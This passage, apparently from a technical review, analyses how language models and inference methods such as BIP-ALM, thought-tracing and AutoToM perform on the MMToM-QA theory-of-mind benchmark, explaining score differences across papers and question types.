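Jin and colleagues report the ratios for two questions. In the first, Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that contains two cupcakes and a plate, and the question is whether she thinks there is a water glass inside, given that she wants one. The fine-tuned LLaMA 2 makes her action 1.82 times as likely if she thinks so than if she doesn't, so BIP-ALM correctly attributes a false belief to her. In the second, Karen opens an oven containing a cupcake and a plate, then closes it, and the question is whether she wants a salmon or a plate. Opening the oven suggests she wants a plate, but closing it without taking the plate suggests she wants a salmon. Together, the two actions favour the salmon by a ratio of 1.32.

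Both answers are right, but only narrowly. Starting from even odds, a ratio of 1.82 gives a probability of 0.65, and 1.32 gives 0.57. Most people would be more certain than that about Karen. The test counts any ratio on the correct side of 1 as a full success, so accuracy doesn't reflect how close these ratios are to 1. An assistant that had to decide whether to fetch the salmon would need likelihoods that differ more between the two hypotheses.

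With video and text, BIP-ALM scored 76.7% using LLaMA 2 and 75.3% using GPT-J, compared with 93.0% for people. With text alone, it scored 70.5% using LLaMA 2 and 71.7% using GPT-J. With video alone, it scored 61.2% and 59.7%, respectively. The next table gives the LLaMA 2 results with video and text, in percent. The last column is for the smaller set, in which people controlled the simulated person.

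| Question type | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Human-controlled behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 True belief | 56.0 | 88.0 | 87.5 |
| 1.2 False belief | 46.0 | 68.0 | 73.7 |
| 1.3 Belief from earlier actions | 96.0 | 85.0 | 96.0 |
| 2.1 Goal, true belief | 66.7 | 62.7 | 60.0 |
| 2.2 Goal, false belief stated | 48.0 | 77.3 | 86.7 |
| 2.3 Goal after looking inside | 29.3 | 72.0 | 60.0 |
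| 2.4 Goal from likely route | 69.3 | 80.0 | 66.7 |
| Overall | 59.7 | 76.7 | 77.0 |

Fine-tuning added 17 points for LLaMA 2 and 10 for GPT-J, which had started at 65.3%. Much of the inverse-planning procedure's accuracy therefore depends on the model having learned how people in this simulator behave. The largest gain was on Type 2.3, where the model needs to expect that someone who finds what they want will take it. The 77.0% accuracy on human-controlled searches suggests that what the model learned extends beyond the planner's behavior and the apartments it has seen.

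The method probably scored 96.0% on Type 1.3 before fine-tuning largely because of how it handles beliefs. It answers "there is" only if deleting one particular place lowers the likelihood more than deleting any of the others, so poor likelihoods will often lead to "there isn't", which is always the right answer in Type 1.3. This would also explain the low scores on Types 1.1 and 1.2, where "there isn't" is always wrong.

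After fine-tuning, a 20-point gap remains between true and false beliefs, which people found equally easy. One possible cause is the prompt. In the theory, a person's actions depend on their goal and belief, but the prompt also gives BIP-ALM's language model the true state, including the contents of closed containers. An object's real location can therefore affect the probability the model assigns to an action.

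In Jin and colleagues' example of a person who wants a cupcake, the model's prediction seems to rely on information that she doesn't have. She is close to the microwave that contains one. Given only the video, the model predicts that she will try somewhere such as a cabinet. Given only the text, it predicts that she will walk to the microwave. Given both, it correctly predicts that she will open the microwave. Jin and colleagues present this as an advantage of combining the two sources. But unless she already had reason to think the cupcake was there, its location is no reason to expect her to go to the microwave.

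BIP-ALM also takes the outlines of all objects in each video frame and the person's three-dimensional pose directly from the simulator. A real camera would supply neither, so the results don't show how errors in recognising objects would affect the method.

Another limitation is that the method reasons in symbols and doesn't model a person's continuous path or the direction they are facing. Jin and colleagues expect this to cause trouble on Type 2.4 questions, which are supposed to depend on the route. Yet LLaMA 2 scored 80.0% on those questions, its best result on any type of goal question. That may be because many of them, like the one about William and the dish bowl, contain other clues. Jin and colleagues also report that the method can't fill in what the video doesn't show, and that the language model sometimes misjudges what a person would do next.

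### Why later papers list about 56%

Two later papers report a score of only 56.17% for BIP-ALM on MMToM-QA. The figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared many methods on five tests and list BIP-ALM at 64.33% on belief questions and 48.00% on goal questions. Chuanyang Jin and Tianmin Shu worked on both papers, so a misunderstanding of the method is unlikely to explain the low score.

Zhang and colleagues don't comment on the drop of 20 points, but their description of the experiment suggests an explanation. To make the comparison fair, they ran all the existing methods of this kind with the same language model, OpenAI's standard GPT-4o. The 76.7% belongs to a version whose language model had been trained on 20,000 samples of household behaviour. Their result is close to the 59.7% for LLaMA 2 before fine-tuning, with a difference of 21 questions out of 600.

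Qian and colleagues repeat the 56.17% in their comparison and label it a "reported setting". Their BIP-ALM figures on the other four tests also match Zhang and colleagues' to the second decimal, so the 56.17% isn't an independent measurement. They describe their evaluation as text-only, although the original run combined information from the text and the video.

The 56% is the right comparison for a method that has had no training on household searches, while the 76.7% is what BIP-ALM can achieve with a language model trained for the purpose. Even GPT-4o, a far more capable model than LLaMA 2, did no better in this role without training. GPT-4o's judgements can't be the whole problem, since Zhang and colleagues' own method, AutoToM, reached 83.0% with the same model.

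The other four tests show how much BIP-ALM depends on the task being a search for an object. It scored 14.5% on Hi-ToM, which tests reasoning about what one person thinks another person thinks, and 33.9% on MuMA-ToM, which involves several people. Zhang and colleagues point out that the method assumes that every goal is to find an object and every belief is about where that object is.

### When people plan badly

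The standard objection to inverse planning is that people are not ideal planners. They take the long way round, check the same cupboard twice and set off before thinking things through. If the observer assumes perfect planning, one careless step can rule out the person's true goal, because a single likelihood close to zero makes the whole product close to zero.

A common remedy is to assume that people usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones, and that the worse an action is, the less often they choose it. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), a study of goal inference when the possible goals aren't listed in advance, uses this formula:

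$$P(a_t \mid s_{t-1}, \pi_t) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\beta\, \hat Q(s_{t-1}, a_t)\big)}{\sum_{a} \exp\!\big(-\beta\, \hat Q(s_{t-1}, a)\big)}$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the estimated length of the shortest path to the goal that begins with a given action, and $\beta$ controls how consistently the person chooses the best action. Suppose one route to the cupcake takes 2 steps and another takes 4. With $\beta = 1$ the person chooses the shorter route 88% of the time, with $\beta = 0.2$ they choose it 60% of the time, and with $\beta = 0$ they choose at random. A lower $\beta$ makes the observer less likely to over-interpret a single odd action, but it also moves every ratio closer to 1, so the observer needs to see more actions before drawing a conclusion.

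Random slips don't explain every bad plan. Someone who hasn't thought far enough ahead may take several sensible-looking steps towards a dead end and then have to turn back. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by building limited planning into the model of the person. The simulated person plans for a while, acts on the result, then plans some more, without ever working out a complete solution. A detour can then be evidence for a goal if it is the sort that someone pursuing that goal would make after too little thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that their method can infer goals even when the person backtracks or makes a mistake that can't be undone.

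Limited planning also makes the observer's job easier, because working out a complete plan for every possible goal often takes too much computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm keeps a set of guesses about the person's goal and current plan, and extends those plans only when a new action comes in.

This answers the objection about planning well, but people also fail to notice things and forget what they have seen. Those errors belong in the factor for belief updates, like the 10% chance that Emily missed the wine glass. An observer can allow for them, but each allowance adds another way to explain the same search with a wrong goal. BIP-ALM doesn't explicitly allow for these errors. Its language model's predictions about people are based on the planner in the training videos, which sees everything in the room that isn't behind a closed door.

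## What models get wrong when asked directly

The simplest way to test a language model on MMToM-QA is direct prompting, in which the model receives the story and the question and answers without any added program or inference procedure. The overall score is hard to interpret because a model can score near 50% either by guessing or by getting some types of question nearly all right and others nearly all wrong. Separate scores for the seven question types are more useful, because each shortcut produces its own pattern of successes and failures.

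### What simple strategies would score

The figures in this part are calculations from the type definitions that Jin and colleagues published, not the results of an experiment.

A solver could rely on recalling where objects are and, when asked about a goal, pick whichever option is in the container the person went to last. It would get every Type 1.1 question right and every Type 1.2 question wrong. It would do well on Type 2.1, where the last container holds the object the person wants, but fail on Types 2.2 and 2.3, where that container holds the wrong option.

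The definitions don't determine the solver's score on the other two types. In Type 1.3, the result depends on whether the object is in the container the person ignored. Charles's fridge has no salmon, so the real location happens to give the right answer. If every Type 1.3 question is like that one, and the solver guesses on Type 2.4, it scores 52% overall. The score falls to 46% if the container in Type 2.1 always holds both options, as James's cabinet does, because the solver then has to guess on those questions too.

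A second solver never reads the story. It answers every belief question with "thinks there is", which is always right in Types 1.1 and 1.2 and always wrong in Type 1.3. In Type 2.2, it picks the object that isn't in the "if" clause and is always right. It guesses on the remaining 225 questions. Its expected number of correct answers is

$$100 + 100 + 0 + 75 + \tfrac{1}{2}(75 + 75 + 75) = 387.5,$$

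which is 64.6% of 600. Luck in the guessing would usually keep the result between 62% and 67%.

A third solver also reads the last action in the story, the only extra information it needs to apply the simple rule that answers every belief question correctly. It therefore also gets the 100 Type 1.3 questions right, which raises its expected score to 81.3%, about one point below the 82.5% that people achieved from the text.

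| Question type | Questions | Real locations | Question only | Question and last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 True belief | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.2 False belief | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.3 Belief from earlier actions | 100 | depends on contents | 0 | 100 |
| 2.1 Goal, true belief | 75 | 50 to 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2.2 Goal, false belief stated | 75 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.3 Goal after looking inside | 75 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
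| 2.4 Goal from likely route | 75 | about 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Overall (%) | 600 | about 46 to 52 | 64.6 | 81.3 |

Jin and colleagues print seven questions in full, one of each type, and all seven fit these patterns. That is a small sample, and the released file may contain questions that depart from the definitions. Giving a model all 600 questions without the stories would be an easy way to check.

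The table also shows which explanations can be ruled out by comparing question types. A model that does well on both Type 1.1 and Type 1.2 isn't relying on where the object is, but it could be answering "thinks there is" every time. If it also does well on Type 1.3, it isn't doing that, but it could still be using the third solver's rule. Type 2.2 provides little evidence of goal inference. That leaves Types 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4, where a solver needs to know something about the search to do better than chance.

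### GPT-4 in 2024

Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the text alone. They tested GPT-4V, which also accepts images, on eight frames from each video, with and without the text. They also tried asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) and giving it two solved examples in the prompt. The scores below are percentages, and the first three columns are for text only.

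| Question type | GPT-4 | GPT-4, step by step | GPT-4, two examples | GPT-4V, text and video | GPT-4V, video only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 True belief | 97.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 94.0 | 64.0 |
| 1.2 False belief | 12.0 | 13.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 34.0 |
| 1.3 Belief from earlier actions | 77.0 | 82.0 | 96.0 | 59.0 | 39.0 |
| 2.1 Goal, true belief | 48.0 | 49.3 | 72.0 | 56.0 | 54.7 |
| 2.2 Goal, false belief stated | 42.7 | 5.3 | 100 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
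| 2.3 Goal after looking inside | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 48.0 |
| 2.4 Goal from likely route | 42.7 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Overall | 48.0 | 44.7 | 66.2 | 44.0 | 46.0 |

GPT-4 scored 97% on true beliefs and 12% on false beliefs, close to the 100% and 0% of the solver that uses real locations. People found the two types equally easy. Jin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can work out the true world state from the text but confuses it with the person's belief. In the example where Elizabeth wants a water glass and is about to open the microwave, GPT-4 answered that she thinks there isn't one inside. There is indeed no glass in the microwave, but if she believed that, her action would be hard to explain.

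The video-only results support the same explanation. Without the text, GPT-4V has no list of what is in the closed containers, so it can't easily answer from the contents. The gap between its scores on true-belief and false-belief questions shrinks from 81 points to 30, and its score on Type 2.3 rises from 4% to 48%, even though it has less information. The list seems to lead it to the wrong answer.

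GPT-4 scored 77% on Type 1.3, which Jin and colleagues call competitive, but a model can also answer the question about Charles's fridge correctly by recalling where the object is. If most of the containers in these questions don't hold the object in question, the 77% is no evidence that GPT-4 followed the person's earlier actions. Splitting the 100 questions by whether the object was really in the container would show how much of the score depends on such recall.

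The explanation works less well for goals. In Type 2.2, a model that ignored Mark's stated belief and went by the contents of the cabinet would choose the water glass every time. GPT-4 did something like this when told to reason step by step, scoring 5.3%, but without that instruction it scored 42.7%, within the range of guessing. GPT-4V scored 26.7% on this type, well below chance, and got the same score with video alone, when it had no inventory to rely on. It may simply favour the water glass because the question has just mentioned one.

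Type 2.3 needs a different explanation. Once Mary has looked inside the cabinet, her belief about the chips matches the world state, so confusing the two can't cause an error. The mistake is about what people do when they find the thing they want. Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 assumes the goal must be something in the container the person opened, and that it fails to recognise that looking inside changes the person's belief. The first part of this explanation is enough to account for GPT-4's score of two out of 75.

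People also found Type 2.3 hard from the text, which never states that Mary left the chips behind. But GPT-4's errors are much too consistent for that omission to fully explain them. Overlooking the chips would not have led it to choose them nearly every time.

Two prompting methods, SimToM and SymbolicToM, shorten the story before GPT-4 answers. SimToM asks the model to cut the story down to what the person knows, and then asks the question. This raised GPT-4's score on Type 1.2 only from 12% to 15%, though it should have helped much more if GPT-4's only problem were confusing belief with world state. But GPT-4 does the cutting itself, so it may make the same mistake at that step. SymbolicToM, which here keeps only the sentences that mention the objects in the question, raised the score to 61%. Those sentences still give the objects' real locations, so part of GPT-4's difficulty with false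 beliefs may have come from the amount of irrelevant text. Neither method helped with Type 2.3, where GPT-4 scored 2.7% with SimToM and 0% with SymbolicToM.

The two solved examples had very different effects across question types. GPT-4's accuracy on Type 2.2 rose from 42.7% to 100%, as one would expect if the examples drew its attention to the condition in the question. Its accuracy on false-belief questions rose to 39%, still below chance, and on Type 2.3 it went from two correct answers to none. Its overall score rose from 48.0% to 66.2%, but 43 of the 109 additional correct answers were on Type 2.2, which a solver can answer without the story.

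GPT-4 did well and badly on the same question types whether a planner produced the searches, as in the main test, or people controlled the simulated person, as in a smaller set. On the smaller set, it scored 100% on true beliefs, about 32% on false beliefs and 13.3% on Type 2.3, though the set is too small for the exact figures to mean much.

### Better on beliefs, still weak on goals

More recent models have largely overcome GPT-4's problem with beliefs. Yi and colleagues tested three models with step-by-step prompting, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, tested reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. These included DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. The two OpenAI models have a setting for how much reasoning to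 do. The scores below are all for text only.

| Model | Source | Beliefs | Goals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Jin and colleagues | 62.0 | 34.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4o | Kim and colleagues | 74.5 | 39.8 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Kim and colleagues | 73.5 | 24.5 | 49.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Kim and colleagues | 71.6 | 37.8 | 55.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Kim and colleagues | 97.1 | 44.9 | 71.5 |
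| o1, low effort | Kim and colleagues | 96.1 | 57.1 | 76.5 |
| Kimi-K2, step by step | Yi and colleagues | 70.6 | 42.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | Yi and colleagues | 85.3 | 43.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, step by step | Yi and colleagues | 93.3 | 51.5 | 69.4 |
| Question-only solver | calculated | 66.7 | 62.5 | 64.6 |

Neither paper reports separate scores for true and false beliefs, but the totals are high enough to draw some conclusions about both. Yi and colleagues drew 50 questions of each type, which makes 150 belief questions. Claude scored 93.3% on these, so it got 10 wrong. Even if all 10 were false-belief questions, it got 40 of those 50 right. Object-location recall would have got every false-belief question wrong and could score at most two-thirds on beliefs overall, as could always answering "thinks there is". Claude, o1 and o3-mini at high effort all score far above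 that, but their scores are still compatible with the simple rule based on the last action.

The goal scores are much lower. A solver that used the giveaway in the Type 2.2 questions and guessed on the rest would score 62.5% on goals, and no model in the table reaches that. Claude got 103 of the 200 goal questions right. If it got all 50 Type 2.2 questions right, it got only 53 of the other 150 right, or 35%, which is far enough below chance to indicate systematic mistakes. If it did better than that on the other 150, it must have got some Type 2.2 questions wrong despite the giveaway.

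Raising the reasoning effort from low to high improved o3-mini's score by 25 points on beliefs but only seven on goals. The overall score of o1 barely changed, at 76.5%, 76.0% and 76.5% for low, medium and high effort. R1 also reasons at length, but its 24.5% on goals is the lowest in the table. Kim and colleagues found that on MMToM-QA, the reasoning models wrote about as much for right answers as for wrong ones, or somewhat more. Stopping too early therefore doesn't seem to explain the goal errors.

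Yi and colleagues give an example of such an error. Karen opens and closes the fridge, then opens and closes the microwave, which contains a bag of chips. The question is whether she wants the chips or a remote control. GPT-4o wrote that she had left the chips and that "it suggests she might be looking for something else", which was correct. In the next sentence it abandoned that inference, stated that nothing she did suggested a search for a remote control, and chose the chips. A program had already given it a correct list of what Karen had seen, so it didn't fail by losing track of events.

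GPT-4o's uncertainty is somewhat reasonable. In a real home, people rarely look for a remote control in a fridge, so Karen's actions would count against the remote control as well as the chips. The simulator puts objects in odd places, which can mislead a model that relies on information about real homes. Kim and colleagues anticipated this problem and replaced the names of rooms and objects with letters, so that a person might be looking for "Object E" in "Room C". The goal scores in their test were still low, so odd locations can't be the main reason for the low scores.

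Kim and colleagues found a similar mistake when they reviewed the errors of models using their inference method. In many cases, the person kept coming across the same object without touching it, and the model took that object to be the goal, even though the repeated sightings should count against it. The models seem to treat an object as more relevant the more often it appears in the story. This would also explain GPT-4's results on Type 2.3, though the last container alone is enough to account for the error in those questions.

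### GPT-5.4 and a change of prompt

The most recent direct-prompting scores come from Qian and colleagues, who ran eight models on all 600 questions in May 2026, using only the text. They compared three prompts. In direct prompting, they told the model to answer from the story. In what they call paradox prompting, they told it to suppose that each option is true and look for a contradiction with the story. In ledger prompting, they told it to keep a written record of the world and of the person's observations, beliefs and goals, and gave it rules such as that people act on their beliefs and not on the hidden truth. Here is the overall accuracy, in percent, of six of the eight models.

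| Model | Direct | Paradox | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.67 | 63.33 | 62.83 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.00 | 43.50 | 34.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.17 | 67.50 | 69.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.33 | 46.67 | 48.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.50 | 48.00 | 47.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.33 | 47.00 | 47.33 |

GPT-5.4's direct score is almost the same as GPT-4's two years earlier, although GPT-5.4 is generally far more capable. GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model that OpenAI lets anyone download, scored 15 points higher than GPT-5.4. A difference in settings could explain this gap. The GPT-OSS models normally reason before they answer, whereas developers can run GPT-5.4 with a lot of reasoning or with none.

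The ledger prompt alone raised GPT-5.4's score on the same questions by about 15 points, so its direct score understates what it can do with this material. But the same prompt slightly lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score, even though the prompt states the principle that GPT-4 seemed to be missing.

Only GPT-OSS-120B scored above the question-only solver's expected score of 64.6%, and only with the two more elaborate prompts. Without scores by question type, one can't tell whether it used a better method than that solver. Qian and colleagues also used recent Gemini and Claude models, but report results for those models only when combined with their own method. Developers have released stronger models since, so these figures don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

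### Why one model has several scores

GPT-4o appears in three of these papers, with overall scores from 44.0% to 61.4%.

| Source | Input | Questions | Prompt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | text and video information, merged into text | apparently all 600 | direct | 44.0 |
| Kim and colleagues | text, with letters for names | 200 | direct | 56.5 |
| Kim and colleagues | text, with letters for names | 200 | step by step | 56.0 |
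| Yi and colleagues | text | 350 | step by step | 61.4 |

Some of this variation is chance. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way with 200 questions, and about five with 350. The difference between 56.5% and 61.4% could easily come from which questions each team drew, but the difference between 44.0% and 56.5% is harder to explain by chance.

The input is one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues used the procedure from Jin and colleagues' inference method to extract information from the video and combine it with the text, and gave the result to every model they compared. This should contain more information than the written story, such as what the person is close to, but the longer and less natural description may make the story harder to follow. The other models they tested this way also did no better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 50.84%, Gemini 2.0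 Flash 48.00% and Llama 3.1 70B 43.83%.

The mix of questions also lowers Yi and colleagues' step-by-step scores. They used 150 questions about beliefs and 200 about goals, on which models do worse, whereas the full test has equal numbers of each. Weighting the two types equally would raise GPT-4o's score from 61.4% to 64.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 69.4% to 72.4%. The scores for Yi and colleagues' own method seem to come from a different set of questions. Its averages weight beliefs and goals equally, and its 91.0% on beliefs with GPT-4o is possible with 300 questions but not with 150. The comparison therefore makes the method's advantage look about three points larger than it would with the same mix.

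At least one discrepancy is probably a misprint. For GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting, Kim and colleagues list 82.3% on beliefs, 56.1% on goals and 56.0% overall. Their sample has roughly equal numbers of belief and goal questions, so the overall score should be about 69%. If the 56.0% is right, the goal score should be about 29%, which is closer to what they report for several other models. These numbers are therefore not reliable evidence that step-by-step prompting made GPT-4o better at goals. Such prompting changed the overall scores of the three other standard models they tested by at most one point.

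Prompts differ between papers. In *Who Knows What*, Liao and colleagues give the open models the state of the apartment and the person's actions under separate headings. They ask for two or three sentences of reasoning about the person's hidden beliefs, intentions or knowledge, then have the model check each option against that reasoning and copy out the right one word for word. Qian and colleagues' direct prompt asks for a single letter on a final line. Liao and colleagues' prompt gives the model more help, because it sorts the information in advance and directs the model to the person's mind. Its answer format is also stricter, since a model could pick the right option but copy it inaccurately.

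Answers in the wrong format can drastically lower a model's score. Qian and colleagues count an answer as wrong if their program can't read it. On Hi-ToM, which tests beliefs about other people's beliefs, Qwen3-8B scored 50.92% with the direct prompt and 0.00% with the paradox prompt. The program probably couldn't read its answers, since a change of prompt is very unlikely to have removed all its ability. Jin and colleagues found that LLaVA, a model that accepts images, scored 43.5% without examples and 3.8% with one example in the prompt, because it often failed to produce either "a" or "b" when the prompt was that long. Kim and colleagues gave the reasoning models extra instructions about the format and report that the models scored significantly lower without them.

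### Reading a score below 50%

Someone who tossed a coin for all 600 questions would usually score between 46% and 54%. GPT-4's 48.0% and GPT-5.4's 48.67% are both in that range, but this doesn't mean that either model was guessing. GPT-4 was right on 97% of one question type and wrong on 97% of another, which its overall score doesn't show. GPT-J, a much smaller and older model, scored slightly higher than GPT-4 overall, with 50.7% on the text, but its results look more like guessing because most of its scores by type were close to 50%.

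GPT-4 got 73 of 75 Type 2.3 questions wrong, though guessing between the two choices would have given a score near 50%. To be wrong this consistently, it had to find the last container in the story, look it up in the inventory and identify which of the two options was inside. Reversing its answers would give a score of 97.3%. Its state tracking was therefore good enough for these questions, at least for the last container. It went wrong in what it concluded from the object being there. The score doesn't show whether it could have drawn the right conclusion with different training or a different prompt.

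A model whose score rises from below 50% to about 50% may not have become better at understanding people. Jin and colleagues trained Video-LLaMA 2, which accepts video, on 7,088 descriptions of scenes and actions from the simulator. Its score with text and video rose from 40.2% to 47.5%. The model may have learned something about the apartments, but its score would also have risen if it had stopped following a pattern that led to wrong answers and guessed instead.

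All of this assumes that the model gave a readable answer. GPT-5.4-mini's 35.00% is much too low to come from guessing between two options on every question. The model may have consistently chosen the object in the last container, as GPT-4 did, or 30% of its answers may have been unreadable and the rest guesses, which would give 35%. GPT-5.4's 48.67% could reflect the same pattern as GPT-4's, good performance on beliefs combined with consistent errors on goals, or, in part, a formatting problem. Telling these apart would require its scores by question type and a count of the answers that the program couldn't read.

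## Methods that make a model weigh explicit hypotheses

When GPT-4 answered directly, it got nearly every Type 2.3 question wrong by choosing an object that the person had just seen and left alone. Perhaps it never checked the two possible goals against what the person did. Researchers can test this by making the model check both goals. If it then answers better, it probably had much of the knowledge it needed and wasn't using it. But the methods that add this check also reorganise the story or add rules about how people behave, so a higher score can have several causes.

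### Shortening the story

SimToM and SymbolicToM change only what the model reads. SimToM cuts the story down to what the person knows, while SymbolicToM keeps only the sentences about the objects in the question. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-4's overall score rose from 48.0% to 52.5% with SimToM and to 63.0% with SymbolicToM, but neither method fixed its errors on Type 2.3 questions.

Removing text from the story can't help GPT-4 answer this type of question. Mary has looked inside the cabinet and knows about the chips, so SimToM should keep them. The question mentions chips, so SymbolicToM keeps the sentence that places them in the cabinet. GPT-4 needs to assume that someone who wants chips and finds some will take them, and the story doesn't include that assumption.

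Zhang and colleagues found that SimToM, which hides from the model what the person doesn't know, raised GPT-4o's accuracy on beliefs from 55.7% to 75.7% but lowered its accuracy on goals from 32.3% to 26.3%. These results fit the explanation that hiding this information makes the model less likely to confuse the person's belief with the actual state of the world, but doesn't help it treat actions as evidence of a goal.

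### Weighing guesses in plain language

Kim and colleagues' thought-tracing method adds the missing comparison. It is based on sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical technique for tracking something hidden by keeping several weighted guesses and updating them as evidence comes in. Here the guesses are sentences about what the person is thinking, and a language model both writes and rates them.

1. The model separates the person's actions from descriptions of the scene, and notes what the person perceived at each step.
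2. It writes four hypotheses about the person's thoughts, which start with equal weights.
3. After each new event, it extends every hypothesis to take account of what happened.
4. It rates how likely the person's action would be under each hypothesis, using six options from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The program converts the ratings into weights that add up to 1.
5. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program draws a new set of four in proportion to the weights. This duplicates strong hypotheses and drops weak ones. If the hypotheses become too similar, the model rewords them.
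6. The model summarises the weighted hypotheses for each step. The program adds these summaries to the story, and the model answers the question from the annotated version.

The model receives the question only at the last step, so it doesn't compare the two answer options while it traces. It may never have considered the correct goal.

The weights are also simpler than in inverse planning, which multiplies the likelihoods of all the actions together. In the formula that Kim and colleagues print, a hypothesis's weight depends on how well it explains the latest action:

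$$w_t^{(i)} \propto P(a_t \mid h_t^{(i)}, \text{what happened before})$$

Here $h_t^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th hypothesis at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. Earlier actions still have an influence through the wording of the hypotheses and which ones resampling kept. But a goal stays the same throughout a search, so a method that doesn't add up the evidence from every step is likely to lose some of it.

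Kim and colleagues tested four models on their 200 text-only questions with renamed rooms and objects. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Method | Beliefs | Goals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | direct | 74.5 | 39.8 | 56.5 |
| | thought-tracing | 78.4 | 37.8 | 60.0 |
| | thought-tracing, then step by step | 93.1 | 42.9 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | direct | 50.0 | 42.9 | 47.0 |
| | thought-tracing | 59.8 | 27.6 | 44.0 |
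| | thought-tracing, then step by step | 79.4 | 35.7 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | direct | 70.6 | 28.6 | 50.0 |
| | thought-tracing | 75.5 | 21.4 | 54.0 |
| | thought-tracing, then step by step | 80.4 | 46.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | direct | 51.0 | 32.7 | 41.5 |
| | thought-tracing | 60.8 | 29.6 | 46.0 |
| | thought-tracing, then step by step | 63.7 | 40.8 | 53.0 |

In Kim and colleagues' own results, thought-tracing alone lowered Llama's overall score by three points and reduced accuracy on goals for all four models, contrary to their claim that it improves every model on every test. Asking the model to reason step by step from the annotated story worked much better, raising overall scores by 11 to 14 points compared with direct prompting. Most of the improvement was on beliefs, and accuracy on goals stayed below 50%.

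Kim and colleagues suspect that the notes on what the person perceived are partly why the models tend to take a repeatedly seen object to be the goal, presumably because the notes mention that object each time. But leaving out the notes lowered GPT-4o's overall score by seven points and Gemini's by two, and didn't change Llama's, so the notes seem to help overall. Giving all hypotheses equal weight lowered GPT-4o's score by four points and Gemini's by nine, drops at least as large as the gains from thought-tracing alone. This suggests that comparing the hypotheses matters, although four points is only eight questions.

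Kim and colleagues also conclude that training models to reason about mathematics and programming doesn't carry over to reasoning about people. Their results on MMToM-QA are mixed. GPT-4o with thought-tracing and step-by-step reasoning beat DeepSeek's R1 by 20 points while producing less than half as much text, but OpenAI's o1 scored 76.5%, higher than any model with thought-tracing.

The evidence is stronger on a reworded set of Sally-Anne-style stories. With low reasoning effort, o3-mini got 62.5% of false-belief questions and 65.5% of true-belief questions right. With high effort, it got 99.5% of the false-belief questions right but only 28.5% of the true-belief ones, because it attributed false beliefs to people who knew the truth. GPT-4o with thought-tracing was more balanced, at 84.5% and 67.5%.

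### Building a model of the person for each question

Thought-tracing relies largely on the language model's impressions to weigh the evidence. AutoToM, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, uses the language model for smaller judgements and does the rest with ordinary arithmetic. It also selects which parts of the person's mind to model, whereas BIP-ALM, the earlier inverse-planning method, always uses the same structure.

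The language model first extracts a timeline of states, actions and anything the person says. It then proposes the smallest model of the person that could answer the question, starting with only the latest time step. For each hidden variable, such as a belief or a goal, it suggests a few possible values. The program discards those that are very unlikely and has the language model estimate the remaining probabilities one at a time. For a question about a belief, a single step might require

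$$P(b^t \mid X) \propto \sum_{o^t,\, g} P(o^t \mid s^t)\, P(b^t \mid o^t, b^{t-1})\, P(a^t \mid b^t, g)\, P(g)$$

Here $X$ is everything the observer knows, $s^t$ is the world state, $o^t$ is what the person sees, $b^t$ is their belief, $g$ is their goal and $a^t$ is their action. The language model estimates each factor on the right, and the program multiplies them and adds up the products over all possible observations and goals.

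The program then decides whether this model of the person is good enough, using a utility score:

$$U(M, q) = -H\big(P(q \mid X)\big) - \alpha\,|M|$$

$M$ is the model, $q$ is what the question asks about, and $|M|$ is the number of hidden variables. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. The second term penalises complicated models, with $\alpha$ set to 0.02. If the utility is below −0.693, the program adds whichever variable raises it most, and repeats this as long as the utility improves. If the utility is still too low, the program includes the previous time step and tries again.

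In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The question is whether she thinks they are fresh. The first model includes what she observes and believes, but not her goal or action, and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 0.693 and the penalty for the two hidden variables is 0.04, so the utility is −0.733. This is too low, so the program adds her goal and action. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet wouldn't use roses she knew were ruined, so her action is evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

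This threshold is easy to reach. With three hidden variables and two possible answers, the program can stop once one answer has a probability of about 67%. The utility also measures only how confident the model is. If the language model's estimates strongly favor a wrong answer, nothing prompts the program to look for more evidence.

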